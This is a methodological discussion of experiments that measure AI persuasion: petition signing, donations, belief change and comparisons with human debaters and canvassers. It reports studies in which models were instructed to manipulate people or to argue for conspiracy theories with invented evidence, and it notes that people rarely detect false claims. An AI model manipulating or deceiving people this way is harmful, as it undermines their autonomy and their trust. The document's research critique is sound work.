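Studies that measure yes/no actions need large samples. With 200 people per group, the meat study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vegetarian vouchers from 20% to about 32%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 people per group. The researcher can't reduce that number by measuring the same action beforehand, since a person can sign a given petition only once. Asking people beforehand how much they support the petition reduces the number, but by less than measuring the same action would.

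If participants take several actions in a row, the earlier ones can affect the later ones. A participant who has just signed a petition may feel that she has done enough and keep her bonus, or she may donate it to be consistent. The action that matters most should therefore come first.

### Saying yes and finishing

Researchers use the word "behavioural" for petition measures that demand very different amounts of effort. Completing a form on a campaign's website is an action, but ticking a box is close to stating an intention. In *Mobilizing Europe's citizens to take action on migration and climate change*, Giebler, Giesseke and colleagues (2025) included what they call a behavioural measure in an election survey in 27 countries to study willingness to support petitions.

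In the British petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues first asked participants whether they wished to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate website, where they entered their first name, last name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation, and clicked a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

Someone who says yes and then abandons the form has stated an intention without acting on it, so this procedure can show how much of an effect disappears between the two. Suppose the meat study used it for a petition about canteens:

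| | Control | Health argument | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they want to sign | 30% | 50% | +20pp |
| Finish signing | 24% | 35% | +11pp |

A researcher who stopped at the first question would report an effect nearly twice as large as the effect on signatures. Of those who said yes, 80% finished in the control group and 70% finished among readers of the health argument. The argument may have persuaded some half-hearted people to say yes who would otherwise have said no, so the lower rate doesn't show that it made people less likely to finish. Both rows should therefore be percentages of everyone assigned to the group.

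### The British petition experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran one experiment in September 2025, with 8,000 participants, and another in March 2026, with 9,950. Some people took part in both, so the total was 14,779 different adults. Each experiment used eight petitions, six of which appeared in both. The causes included electoral reform, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. Software assigned each participant to one petition, and about a fifth of participants to a control conversation on a neutral subject.

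In September, participants could also give part of their own bonus to the organisation behind the petition, or raise money for it by clicking up to 100 times at 3p a click. At the end, they could leave what they had raised with that organisation or move it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In March, participants chose whether 25p went to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither.

| Action | Experiment | Effect of a persuasive conversation |
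|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | September | +12.8pp |
| Signing the petition | March | +19.7pp |
| Leaving money with the organisation | September | +11.3pp |
| Directing 25p to the organisation | March | +6.1pp |
| Giving away part of the bonus | September | +4.9% of the bonus (8p) |
| Clicking to raise money | September | +2.3 clicks (7p) |

The conversations had large effects on signing but small effects on how much of their own money and effort participants gave. Bonuses ranged from 50p to £4. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, conversations raised gifts by 12p, about 4% of the average bonus in those groups. The effect on clicking came partly from the child poverty petition and was no longer statistically significant without it.

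Strategies designed to make people act can explain at most part of why the March models got more signatures. The same instruction to give facts about the issue raised signing by about 12 points in September and 16 in March. The models and some of the petitions had also changed between the two experiments.

Every persuasive conversation was about the petition, while the control conversations were about other subjects, such as fluoride. The effect on signing therefore includes any signatures people gave simply because they had heard about the petition and a chatbot had encouraged them to sign it. A second control group, whose chatbot described the petition neutrally, would show how much the persuasion itself added.

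### Whether attitudes and signatures favour the same strategy

The March experiment compared eight strategies. The models could stir up emotion, help participants plan when and how to act, describe them as people who live by their values, or lead them from small commitments to larger ones. They could also ask participants to imagine regretting inaction, give facts about the issue, or explain what one person's action achieves. The eighth, a combined strategy, let the model choose among the other seven.

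The combined strategy did best on signing, at 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and gradual commitment at 20.6. Facts about the issue came last at 16.2, although they were among the best ways to change attitudes. The effects on support for the petition varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the September experiment. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that research on attitudes may be a poor guide to how AI affects behaviour.

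These are argument-level correlations, but they rest on very few conditions. To calculate a 95% interval for a correlation *r* across *n* conditions, a researcher converts it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{1+r}{1-r}\right), \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

She then goes 1.96 standard errors either way and converts the two ends back into correlations.

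| | Correlation | 95% interval | True correlation needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| September (15 conditions) | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 | 0.67 |
| March (8 strategies) | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Both combined | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 | 0.59 |

The data are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a fairly useful one. Even with thousands of participants, a study would need about 29 conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3.

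Random error in the effects makes a real relationship even harder to see. In March, the test for differences between strategies on signing gave a statistic of 22.4, compared with an average of 7 expected by chance alone. Roughly 69% of the variation between the strategies was therefore real ((22.4 − 7) ÷ 22.4), so even a perfect relationship with attitudes would appear as a correlation of about 0.83 (√0.69).

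The September conditions had only about 430 people each, so chance could easily shift a signing rate by 2.4 points. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability of the measured effects would be about 0.41. A true correlation of 0.60 would then appear as 0.38 at most, which is well inside the interval.

The results on factual information are better evidence that attitudes and signing respond to different things. In September, conditions in which participants reported learning more from the conversations had larger effects on support (a correlation of 0.87) but not on signing (−0.15). With only 15 conditions, the interval for the signing correlation is wide (−0.61 to 0.39), but its upper end is still well below 0.87. The March correlations were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16.

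The researchers also randomised the instruction to give facts. In September, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts, but it raised signing by about 12 points and the other prompts raised it by about 13. In March, facts raised signing by 16 points and the other strategies by 20 on average. The margin of error on that difference is about 3 points, so facts were probably a slightly worse way to get signatures. A campaign that chose facts because they change attitudes would have got about seven fewer signatures per hundred conversations than one that used the combined strategy. The true loss is probably a little smaller, because the combined strategy had the best result of the eight, and the best result is usually partly due to chance.

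Part of the explanation may be that signing rose mainly among people who already supported a petition (rating their support 6 or 7 out of 7 beforehand), while attitudes moved mainly among the rest. Facts can give sceptics a reason to change their minds, but supporters already agree and may only need a prompt to sign now. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits an old distinction in political science between persuading people and mobilising them.

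Two differences may explain why the experiments seem to contradict O'Keefe's 2021 review, in which the message versions that did better on attitudes and intentions mostly did better on behaviour too. O'Keefe compared different ways of writing a message, whereas some of the March strategies aimed at opinions and others at action. The experiments also measured support for the petition, not intention to sign it. Asking "How likely are you to sign this petition today?" might well have ranked the strategies correctly. The results are a good reason not to use attitudes to choose a strategy for getting people to act, but they don't show whether intentions could be used instead.

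### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and actions in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. The 10,101 participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked with the model or read one-sided information cards. The researchers gave the model the same hidden goal in two versions of the conversation. In one, they told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear. In the other, they did not mention those techniques and told it not to deceive anyone.

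The researchers measured changes in belief in two ways, depending on where a person started. If people were neutral or already leaned towards the model's side, their belief counted as strengthened when it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. If they leaned the other way, their belief counted as flipped when their answer crossed 50. These thresholds are easy to explain, but they discard information about the size of the change. For example, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, even though the much larger move from 60 to 78 doesn't count at all.

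Each participant then had two chances to act, one free and one that cost money. In the policy studies, people could say they wanted to sign a petition anonymously, and could give part of a bonus of about £3 to a non-profit. In finance, they could ask to speak to an adviser, and could stake a bonus on the investment strategy they had just chosen. In health, they could ask to consult an adviser, and could swap part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

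The non-profits, funds and supplements did not exist. The researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up, and told participants the truth at the end. Using fictional options lets researchers study harmful advice without anyone taking a dubious supplement, but it works only if participants believe the options are real.

The table shows the share of people with each outcome after reading the cards and after talking with the model instructed to manipulate. The percentages come from the researchers' raw counts for all three countries.

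| Outcome | Policy: cards → model | Finance: cards → model | Health: cards → model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 47% → 56% | 17% → 49% | 58% → 59% |
| Belief flipped | 31% → 49% | 35% → 65% | 46% → 55% |
| Free action | 34% → 40% | 17% → 20% | 20% → 21% |
| Action that cost money | 12% → 15% | 52% → 62% | 10% → 11% |

The researchers report these results as odds ratios, which can make an effect seem larger than percentages do. The odds of a strengthened belief in finance were 4.8 times as high with the model, but the share of people whose belief strengthened nearly tripled, from 17% to 49%.

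Effects on belief did not reliably predict effects on action. In finance, the model had by far its largest effects on belief, but the rise in requests for an adviser was not statistically significant. In health, the manipulative model flipped more people's preferences than the cards did, yet had no detectable effect on either action. In the policy studies, it increased interest in the petition, but the rise in donations was not significant.

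The finance result on money needs careful interpretation because people staked the bonus on whichever strategy they had chosen. Someone who ignored the model's advice and picked the safe fund could still invest. Investing was also a sensible bet, since a British participant's £1 would become £2 if the strategy did well and 50p if it did badly, an average of £1.25 at even odds. The extra investors may have felt more confident after a conversation about funds, without acting against their own interests.

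The effects in health may be small partly because the cards were persuasive. They took the form of reviews by other users, and 58% of people who read them strengthened their belief, compared with 17% in finance. The model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards, at 50%. Participants also found the chatbot less helpful and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects.

Results also differed between countries. Indian participants were more likely to take the actions on policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons combined people who talked with the model and people who read the cards, so they may show how readily people in each country agree to such requests rather than how strongly the model influenced them.

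### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including guilt, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. If cues were spread randomly across replies, about 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one with those instructions, and about 37% without them.

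This large difference in exposure had little effect on the results. The two versions flipped 49% and 46% of opposing beliefs, interested 40% and 39% of people in the petition, and got donations from 14.7% and 14.6%. The margin of error for the petition is about 4 points, so a small advantage for manipulation is possible. Manipulative instructions helped significantly in some other comparisons, such as strengthening beliefs in finance and flipping preferences in health.

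Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had attacked an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, but the model may also appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The researchers can't separate these explanations because they randomised the model's general instructions, not whether it used each cue. They also didn't correct for the many comparisons they made.

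Errors in detecting cues would hide some of the relationship. The model that searched for the cues was 95% accurate on clear examples, but agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of mostly difficult cases. A better test would randomly assign participants to either a chatbot that uses guilt or one that makes the same argument without it.

### When beliefs change but posts do not

AI can also have different effects on what people believe and what they are willing to say in public. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, and was allowed to invent evidence. In the last of four experiments, 1,272 people each talked with one of four models. Before and after the conversation, they rated their belief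 from 0 to 100, wrote a mock social media post, and said how likely they would be to share it.

Five language models scored each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), and the researchers used the median. One author scored 150 posts by hand and agreed with the models 87% of the time on whether a post was for or against the theory. The main outcome was a post's distance from 50 multiplied by the stated chance of sharing it. A post that scores 80, with a 60% chance of sharing, counts as 18 (30 × 0.6). If the writer becomes more convinced and writes a post that scores 90, but is only 20% likely to share it, the result falls to 8 (40 × 0.2).

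For a simpler summary, the researchers counted people whose post took a side and whose likelihood of sharing it was above 50. The table shows the results for each model when it was instructed to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief | Change in share who would post in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | +8.8pp |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | +8.5pp |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | +4.1pp |
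| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | −20.8pp |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to argue for the theory and argued against it instead. The other three models raised belief substantially, but none had a statistically significant effect on favourable posts. When told to argue against the theory, the same three lowered belief by 17 to 25 points, about as much as they had raised it. But across all four models, arguing against the theory cut the share of people who would post in favour of it by 23.9 points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2 points.

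Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Even among people whose belief in the theory had not fallen, the posts became less favourable on average after a debunking conversation. Belief and posting were still correlated across people, at 0.41 when the model argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it. As with ratings, this correlation did not mean that the treatments affected both measures in the same way.

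A mock post is part action and part intention. Participants wrote it, but nobody else would read it, and they only estimated how likely they were to share it. The experiment also had no group that wrote two posts without a persuasive conversation in between. Costello and colleagues left out this group because earlier work had found almost no change in belief after unrelated conversations, but that doesn't show that posts stay the same. If people are generally less willing to share a second post on the same subject, this would hide part of any rise in favourable posts and exaggerate any fall.

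Persuasion ratings, changes in belief and posts each showed a different result. In the first of the four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference small enough to be chance. But participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. They had all chosen a theory they found partly credible, so the model arguing for it was building on their suspicions while the other was challenging them. In the later experiment, posts favoured the model that debunked conspiracy theories.

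### Convincing advice and unchanged decisions

A study of donations also found a difference in ratings without a difference in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real money after talking with an AI adviser, talking with another person, or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more convincing, rational and trustworthy than the human ones, and also as more sycophantic. The AI advisers shared more facts and more often gave reasons for their recommendations, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

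Equal average donations don't prove that the AI persuaded nobody, because it could have led some people to give more and others to give less. Comparing each person's decision with the advice they received would help, although an adviser may also recommend what the person already wanted to do. Persuasive conversations can raise donations, as they did by 8p per person in the September petition experiment.

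Ratings can also stop predicting action when AI changes how people write. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examines Change.org petitions from before and after the site introduced an AI writing tool. Graduate students rated a random sample, with three ratings per petition, and found the later petitions better written and more persuasive, but those petitions were no more successful.

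Before the tool arrived, petitions with higher ratings tended to do better, but afterwards the relationship became weaker or even negative. Other changes on the site between the two periods could have contributed. Perhaps a well-written petition used to be a sign that its organiser had time, commitment and a network of supporters, and the tool then let organisers without these produce good writing too. If so, ratings predicted success in the earlier period mainly because highly rated petitions tended to have good organisers, and making a petition more persuasive to raters would not have won it many more signatures.

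## Comparing AI with human persuaders

Charities already pay people to ask strangers for money, and political parties send volunteers to argue with voters. How much difference persuasive AI makes depends partly on how persuasive these people are. Researchers can compare the two by randomly assigning participants to an AI or a human persuader. The result may depend on which humans they choose, since AI could be more persuasive than a survey worker paid £12 an hour but less persuasive than a world debating champion.

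### Choices that can decide the result

Whether a language model is more persuasive than humans depends on which humans the researcher recruits. Suppose the meat study compares a model with people, all arguing for a meat-free day by text chat. The model raises support by 10 points, an average member of an online panel by 4, and an experienced campaigner for a vegetarian charity by 11.

| Choice | Tends to favour the AI | Tends to favour the humans |
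|---|---|---|
| Who the humans are | Members of an online panel | People with a record of persuading others |
| Pay and preparation | A flat fee and no notice | Bonuses for results and days to prepare |
| Length and speed | No limits | A cap at human length and typing speed |
| Topics and sides | Assigned at random | Chosen by the humans |
| Outcome | The one the AI's instructions were designed for | The one the humans work for in their jobs |

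Pay and preparation matter because testers can underestimate people, just as they can underestimate a model, by making too little effort to get a good performance out of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, makes this point and requires researchers to report how much time people had and what resources they could use. For full marks, researchers must also report how people were motivated.

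Whether to limit length and speed depends on what the researcher wants to know. A charity deciding whether to replace its canvassers with a model should let the model write as much and as fast as it would in use. Someone who wants to know whether the model argues better word for word has to give it and the human persuaders the same number of words.

Whether AI or human persuaders appear more effective can also depend on the outcome measured. In Cheung's donation study, participants rated AI advisers as more convincing than human ones but gave no more money after talking to them.

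*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, rather than a person in a chat, as the human side of its comparison with chatbots. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. This is useful to a campaign choosing between adverts and chatbots, provided voters would sit through a chat in which the bot typically wrote 614 words. The result doesn't show that a bot would persuade people more than a person in the same chat would.

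For the minimum wage, the second issue, the video failed to load, so Chen and colleagues used the human result from an earlier experiment. The human effect was 9.7 points as first reported and 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two samples. The chatbots' effect was larger than both, at 13.6 points. But the adjustment removed over a third of the human effect, which shows why it is better to test chatbots and humans on the same people at the same time.

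### GPT-4 in ten-minute debates

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Software assigned each person a side and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

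The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

Only the first result is statistically significant. People often quote it as "81% higher odds" or as "more persuasive 64% of the time", which are different statistics from the same comparison.

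Odds are the number of people who end up above a given answer for each person who doesn't. Suppose people who debated a human end up evenly spread over the five answers, so 40% choose one of the top two. Their odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising the odds by 81% gives 1.21, so 55% of those who debated GPT-4 would choose one of the top two. That is 15 percentage points more, or a relative increase of 37%.

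The 64% comes from converting the odds ratio into a share:

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 0.644$$

The 64% figure applies to pairs of people, one who debated GPT-4 and one who debated a human, and leaves out pairs who ended up equally persuaded. In the example above, the person who debated GPT-4 agrees more with their opponent in 49% of pairs and less in 31%, with 20% tied. Without the ties, the person who debated GPT-4 agrees more in 62% of pairs. This is slightly below 64% because the conversion is exact only for yes/no outcomes.

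Odds are easily mistaken for probabilities. A 2024 version of the result reported 81.7% higher odds of increasing agreement. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an "81.7% higher probability", although Salvi worked on both papers. On the original 1–5 scale, GPT-4 with personal data had an advantage of 0.36 points.

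The human opponents had little reason to do well, since they received about $3.15 for taking part and no bonus for persuading anyone. They had three or four minutes to write each contribution, and those given personal data got no extra time to work out how to use it. Many had to defend a side they didn't believe in, although Salvi and colleagues found no sign that this made them less persuasive.

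GPT-4 had a handicap too, because the researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage. The humans wrote more, so GPT-4 did not win by writing longer arguments.

Participants also argued their own side for ten minutes, which may have convinced them of it. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move away from their opponent's view. An AI can therefore outperform human opponents in this format while changing few minds.

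### A quiz with paid persuaders

Schoenegger and colleagues offered human persuaders a bonus for success. In February 2025, Americans took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. The roughly 350 human persuaders were paid £5 each, and the 50 most successful earned another £10.

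The main outcome was compliance, meaning how often people chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

| Persuader argued for | Human | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| The wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Either | 59.9% | 67.5% |

Compliance rates include people who would have chosen the persuader's answer without any persuasion. Participants who worked alone got 70% right, so most of the 85% in the first row would have complied anyway. The bottom row is easier to interpret because the software picked the persuader's side at random from two answers, so someone who ignored the persuader would comply half the time. Compared with that 50% baseline, the human persuaders added about 10 percentage points and Claude about 17.5. Claude's effect was about 77% larger than the human persuaders', although its compliance rate was only 13% higher in relative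 terms.

This outcome has an advantage over a rating or an attitude question because quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, which gave them a reason not to agree out of politeness. But people seldom care about trivia such as which river is longest, and they are easier to persuade about it than about immigration.

The quiz also tested the persuaders' knowledge. The researchers gave human persuaders the correct answers to the general knowledge questions but banned them from searching the web. One of them, when asked about the painter Edvard Munch, wrote only "I know him well and he painted The Scream." Claude described the painting and gave its auction price. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans.

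Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, so a one-question quiz would have made Claude look much more persuasive. In exploratory analyses, the decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who had confidently rejected one of Claude's false claims complied less afterwards, but rejecting a human's false claim had no detectable effect on later compliance.

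Schoenegger and colleagues later tested another language model, DeepSeek v3, which achieved 62.6% compliance, compared with 59.3% for the human persuaders on the same types of question. The difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also weaker evidence than the Claude result, because the human figures came from the first experiment and participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments.

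### Debaters and canvassers

Neither experiment tested people who are good at persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Like *The levers of political persuasion*, the first three measured opinions on British policies before and after a text chat, but the chat partner was either an AI or a human. The researchers didn't tell participants which.

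| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect on attitudes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 panel members | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best panel members from a tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation | 8 hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
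| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The last three groups also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they voted on which policies everyone would argue, picking the ones they expected to argue best themselves. A study with only the first group would have found nearly twice as large a lead as a study with only the debaters.

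The tournament began with 1,154 panel members, and its best performers did 2.5 points better than ordinary members. Talent may explain only part of this gap. The researchers estimate that real differences in skill within a group have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so even if the tournament had identified the most skilled tenth perfectly, they would be only 1.2 points better than average (1.75 × 0.7). The extra pay and practice may explain some of the rest.

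Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for individuals who could match the AI, and found none among 318 estimates of people's persuasiveness. This finding is not conclusive, because most people had between 8 and 25 conversations, too few to measure one person precisely. The statistical model therefore adjusted each estimate towards the average for the person's group. Without that adjustment, three people scored significantly above the AI's average. The researchers dismiss them because chance alone should produce about 16, but that figure assumes everybody is exactly as persuasive as the AI. If most people are clearly less persuasive, chance produces fewer, so one or two of the three might be real exceptions. Testing the three again on a few hundred conversations each would show whether they are.

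The format did not suit the human experts especially well. Debaters and canvassers mostly work by speaking, but here they had to type, and they couldn't paste in prepared text or write while waiting for a reply. The AI had instructions to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier British experiments on political persuasion. The human persuaders got no feedback on how persuasive they were until the second experiment. Their results show how well they did in this kind of typed chat, and they might do better in person.

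### When AI writes at human speed

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

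The researchers also tested a version of the AI restricted to shorter messages and slower replies. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken 95 seconds. The restricted version averaged 55 words and waited 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The AI's advantage in these experiments therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, the result doesn't show which matters more. An experiment with two more versions of the AI, one that wrote long messages slowly and one that wrote short messages immediately, could separate the two effects.

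The match with the debaters was also not quite exact. Conversations with the restricted AI averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so the AI wrote about 350 words per conversation and the debaters about 280. The debaters may have been slightly more persuasive per word.

Longer messages have room for more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R²). The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 67% to 97%, because there were so few conditions, but even the lower end is a strong relationship.

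The researchers measured the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling is associated with the same increase in persuasion. An increase from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and the unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one. If the number of claims explains the whole difference, each doubling adds about 2.6 points.

The number of claims may not explain all of the difference in persuasion. As in the earlier British experiments, nobody randomised the number of claims, and conditions with more claims also had more words and, in the AI's case, faster replies. When the researchers put claims and words into the same model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion, so length alone is less likely to be responsible. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor than the number of claims of any kind (an R² of 0.75).

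In the quiz, Claude's use of confident words such as "absolutely" and "completely" statistically accounted for part of its advantage over humans. But in the experiments against experts, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and was still more persuasive, so a confident style is unlikely to be the general reason AI persuades.

### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

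Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points, or about 7p. The difference of 14.7 points has a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1, so the AI clearly raised donations more. The paper's claim that the AI was "more than 3x" as effective is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

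The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking with the AI than after talking with a canvasser, and donors in the AI group also gave more. The difference in amounts is weaker evidence because it covers only donors, and the AI may have attracted a different kind of donor.

As in the petition experiments, participants were giving away a bonus they had just received, whereas canvassers usually have to persuade people to give their own money. The experiment is good evidence about small gifts measured immediately after a text chat. The researchers no longer found an effect on donations when they contacted participants again in September 2026.

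### Ratings that all favour the AI

After the donation experiment, participants answered 14 questions about their conversation partner, two for each of the seven single strategies in the March petition experiment. The AI got higher ratings than the canvassers on every question.

This probably doesn't mean that the AI was better at everything, because its leads don't match its instructions. The researchers had told it to use one strategy, explaining what donations achieve, and it led on that by 10.3 points out of 100. It led by more on planning (15.0 points) and on building up commitment (12.6 points), which it had not been told to use. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

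Participants who felt generally convinced may have given high ratings on every question, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings favoured the more persuasive side, but with only two sides, there was an even chance of this happening by luck. The ratings also can't show which strategy produced the donations. The researchers would have had to randomise the strategies to find that out, as in the petition experiment.

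Ratings were more informative when the researchers restricted the length and speed of the AI's responses. Ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood people fell by about half as much, while ratings of how human it seemed rose by 7.5 points. A general good impression of the AI can't explain why some ratings fell while another rose, so people evidently noticed that they were getting less information.

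Participants were much worse at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Asking people whether the AI that persuaded them was honest therefore reveals almost nothing, so researchers have to check its claims.

### What an average over many comparisons means

Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 estimates of the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was *g* = 0.02 in favour of AI (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), which they concluded was not significant.

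Their list of studies shows what went into that average:

| Outcome | Estimates | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | 4 | GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Support for a policy | 3 | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Agreement with a claim | 1 | GPT-3 |
| Persuasion ratings | 2 | GPT-3 |
| Behavioural intention | 1 | GPT-4 |
| Compliance in a quiz | 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The human comparisons were just as mixed, including Salvi's unpractised debaters, Schoenegger's paid quiz persuaders and the official vaccination messages that Karinshak et al. compared with hand-picked GPT-3 messages. Hölbling and colleagues used ratings only where a study offered nothing closer to a change in belief or behaviour. That is a sensible way to choose an outcome within a study, but it doesn't make outcomes comparable across studies.

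An average is useful when the studies estimate roughly the same thing. If one experiment finds that AI arguments get ratings 0.3 standard deviations higher than human ones, and another finds that they reduce donations by 0.3 standard deviations compared with human ones, the average is zero, although neither experiment found that AI and humans were equal. The statistic *I*², the share of the variation between estimates that goes beyond what chance would produce, helps to check whether studies are estimating the same thing. Here it was 76%, so most of the variation came from real differences between the studies.

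A rough estimate from the published figures, assuming the 12 estimates have similar weights, is that the true differences have a standard deviation of about 0.11. About 95% of them would then lie between −0.19 and 0.23. Either AI or humans could therefore have a modest advantage depending on the set-up, and the average of 0.02 doesn't indicate which.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by AI model, topic and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. Together, these accounted for 82% of it. But their statistical model estimated six coefficients from 12 results, and GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came out as more persuasive than GPT-4. The researchers warn that the statistical model may fit chance patterns in the data.

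The average also doesn't describe current models. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of those in the table. The average also excludes the experiments that compared AI with debaters or canvassers. If attitudes in those experiments had a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI's lead of 8.2 points over ordinary panel members would be about 0.33 standard deviations, well above the range just calculated.

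A later analysis of the same question shows how much the average depends on which results it includes. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, built an AI system that finds studies and pools them without human help. It took 20 estimates from eight studies, five of which were also in the earlier review. Its average was 0.14, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23, and the *I*² was even higher, at 88%. One of the added studies measured which messages people preferred, and the lead author of the earlier review judged that study irrelevant.

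Taherinezhad and colleagues count the two averages as similar because they differ by less than 0.20. That tolerance is ten times the original estimate, and calling the averages similar obscures the fact that one review found no significant difference while the other found AI more persuasive. A reviewer with enough studies should calculate separate averages for ratings, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and separate panel members from professionals within each. With seven or eight studies, most of those groups would contain one or two results, and listing them would be clearer than averaging them.

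## Whether effects last and occur outside paid surveys

Nearly all the effects described so far come from answers people gave within minutes of reading an argument or talking with a chatbot. But a canteen may not decide about meat-free days for another month, and most of its customers will never take part in a study. To forecast what an argument will achieve, a researcher also needs to know how quickly its effect fades and how many people would read it without being paid.

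### When to ask again

In a follow-up, researchers ask everyone, including the control group, the outcome question again days or months later. How long they should wait depends on when people will act on their opinion. In the meat study, a week is long enough to ask about meals, but if a canteen vote is in three months, researchers should follow up then.

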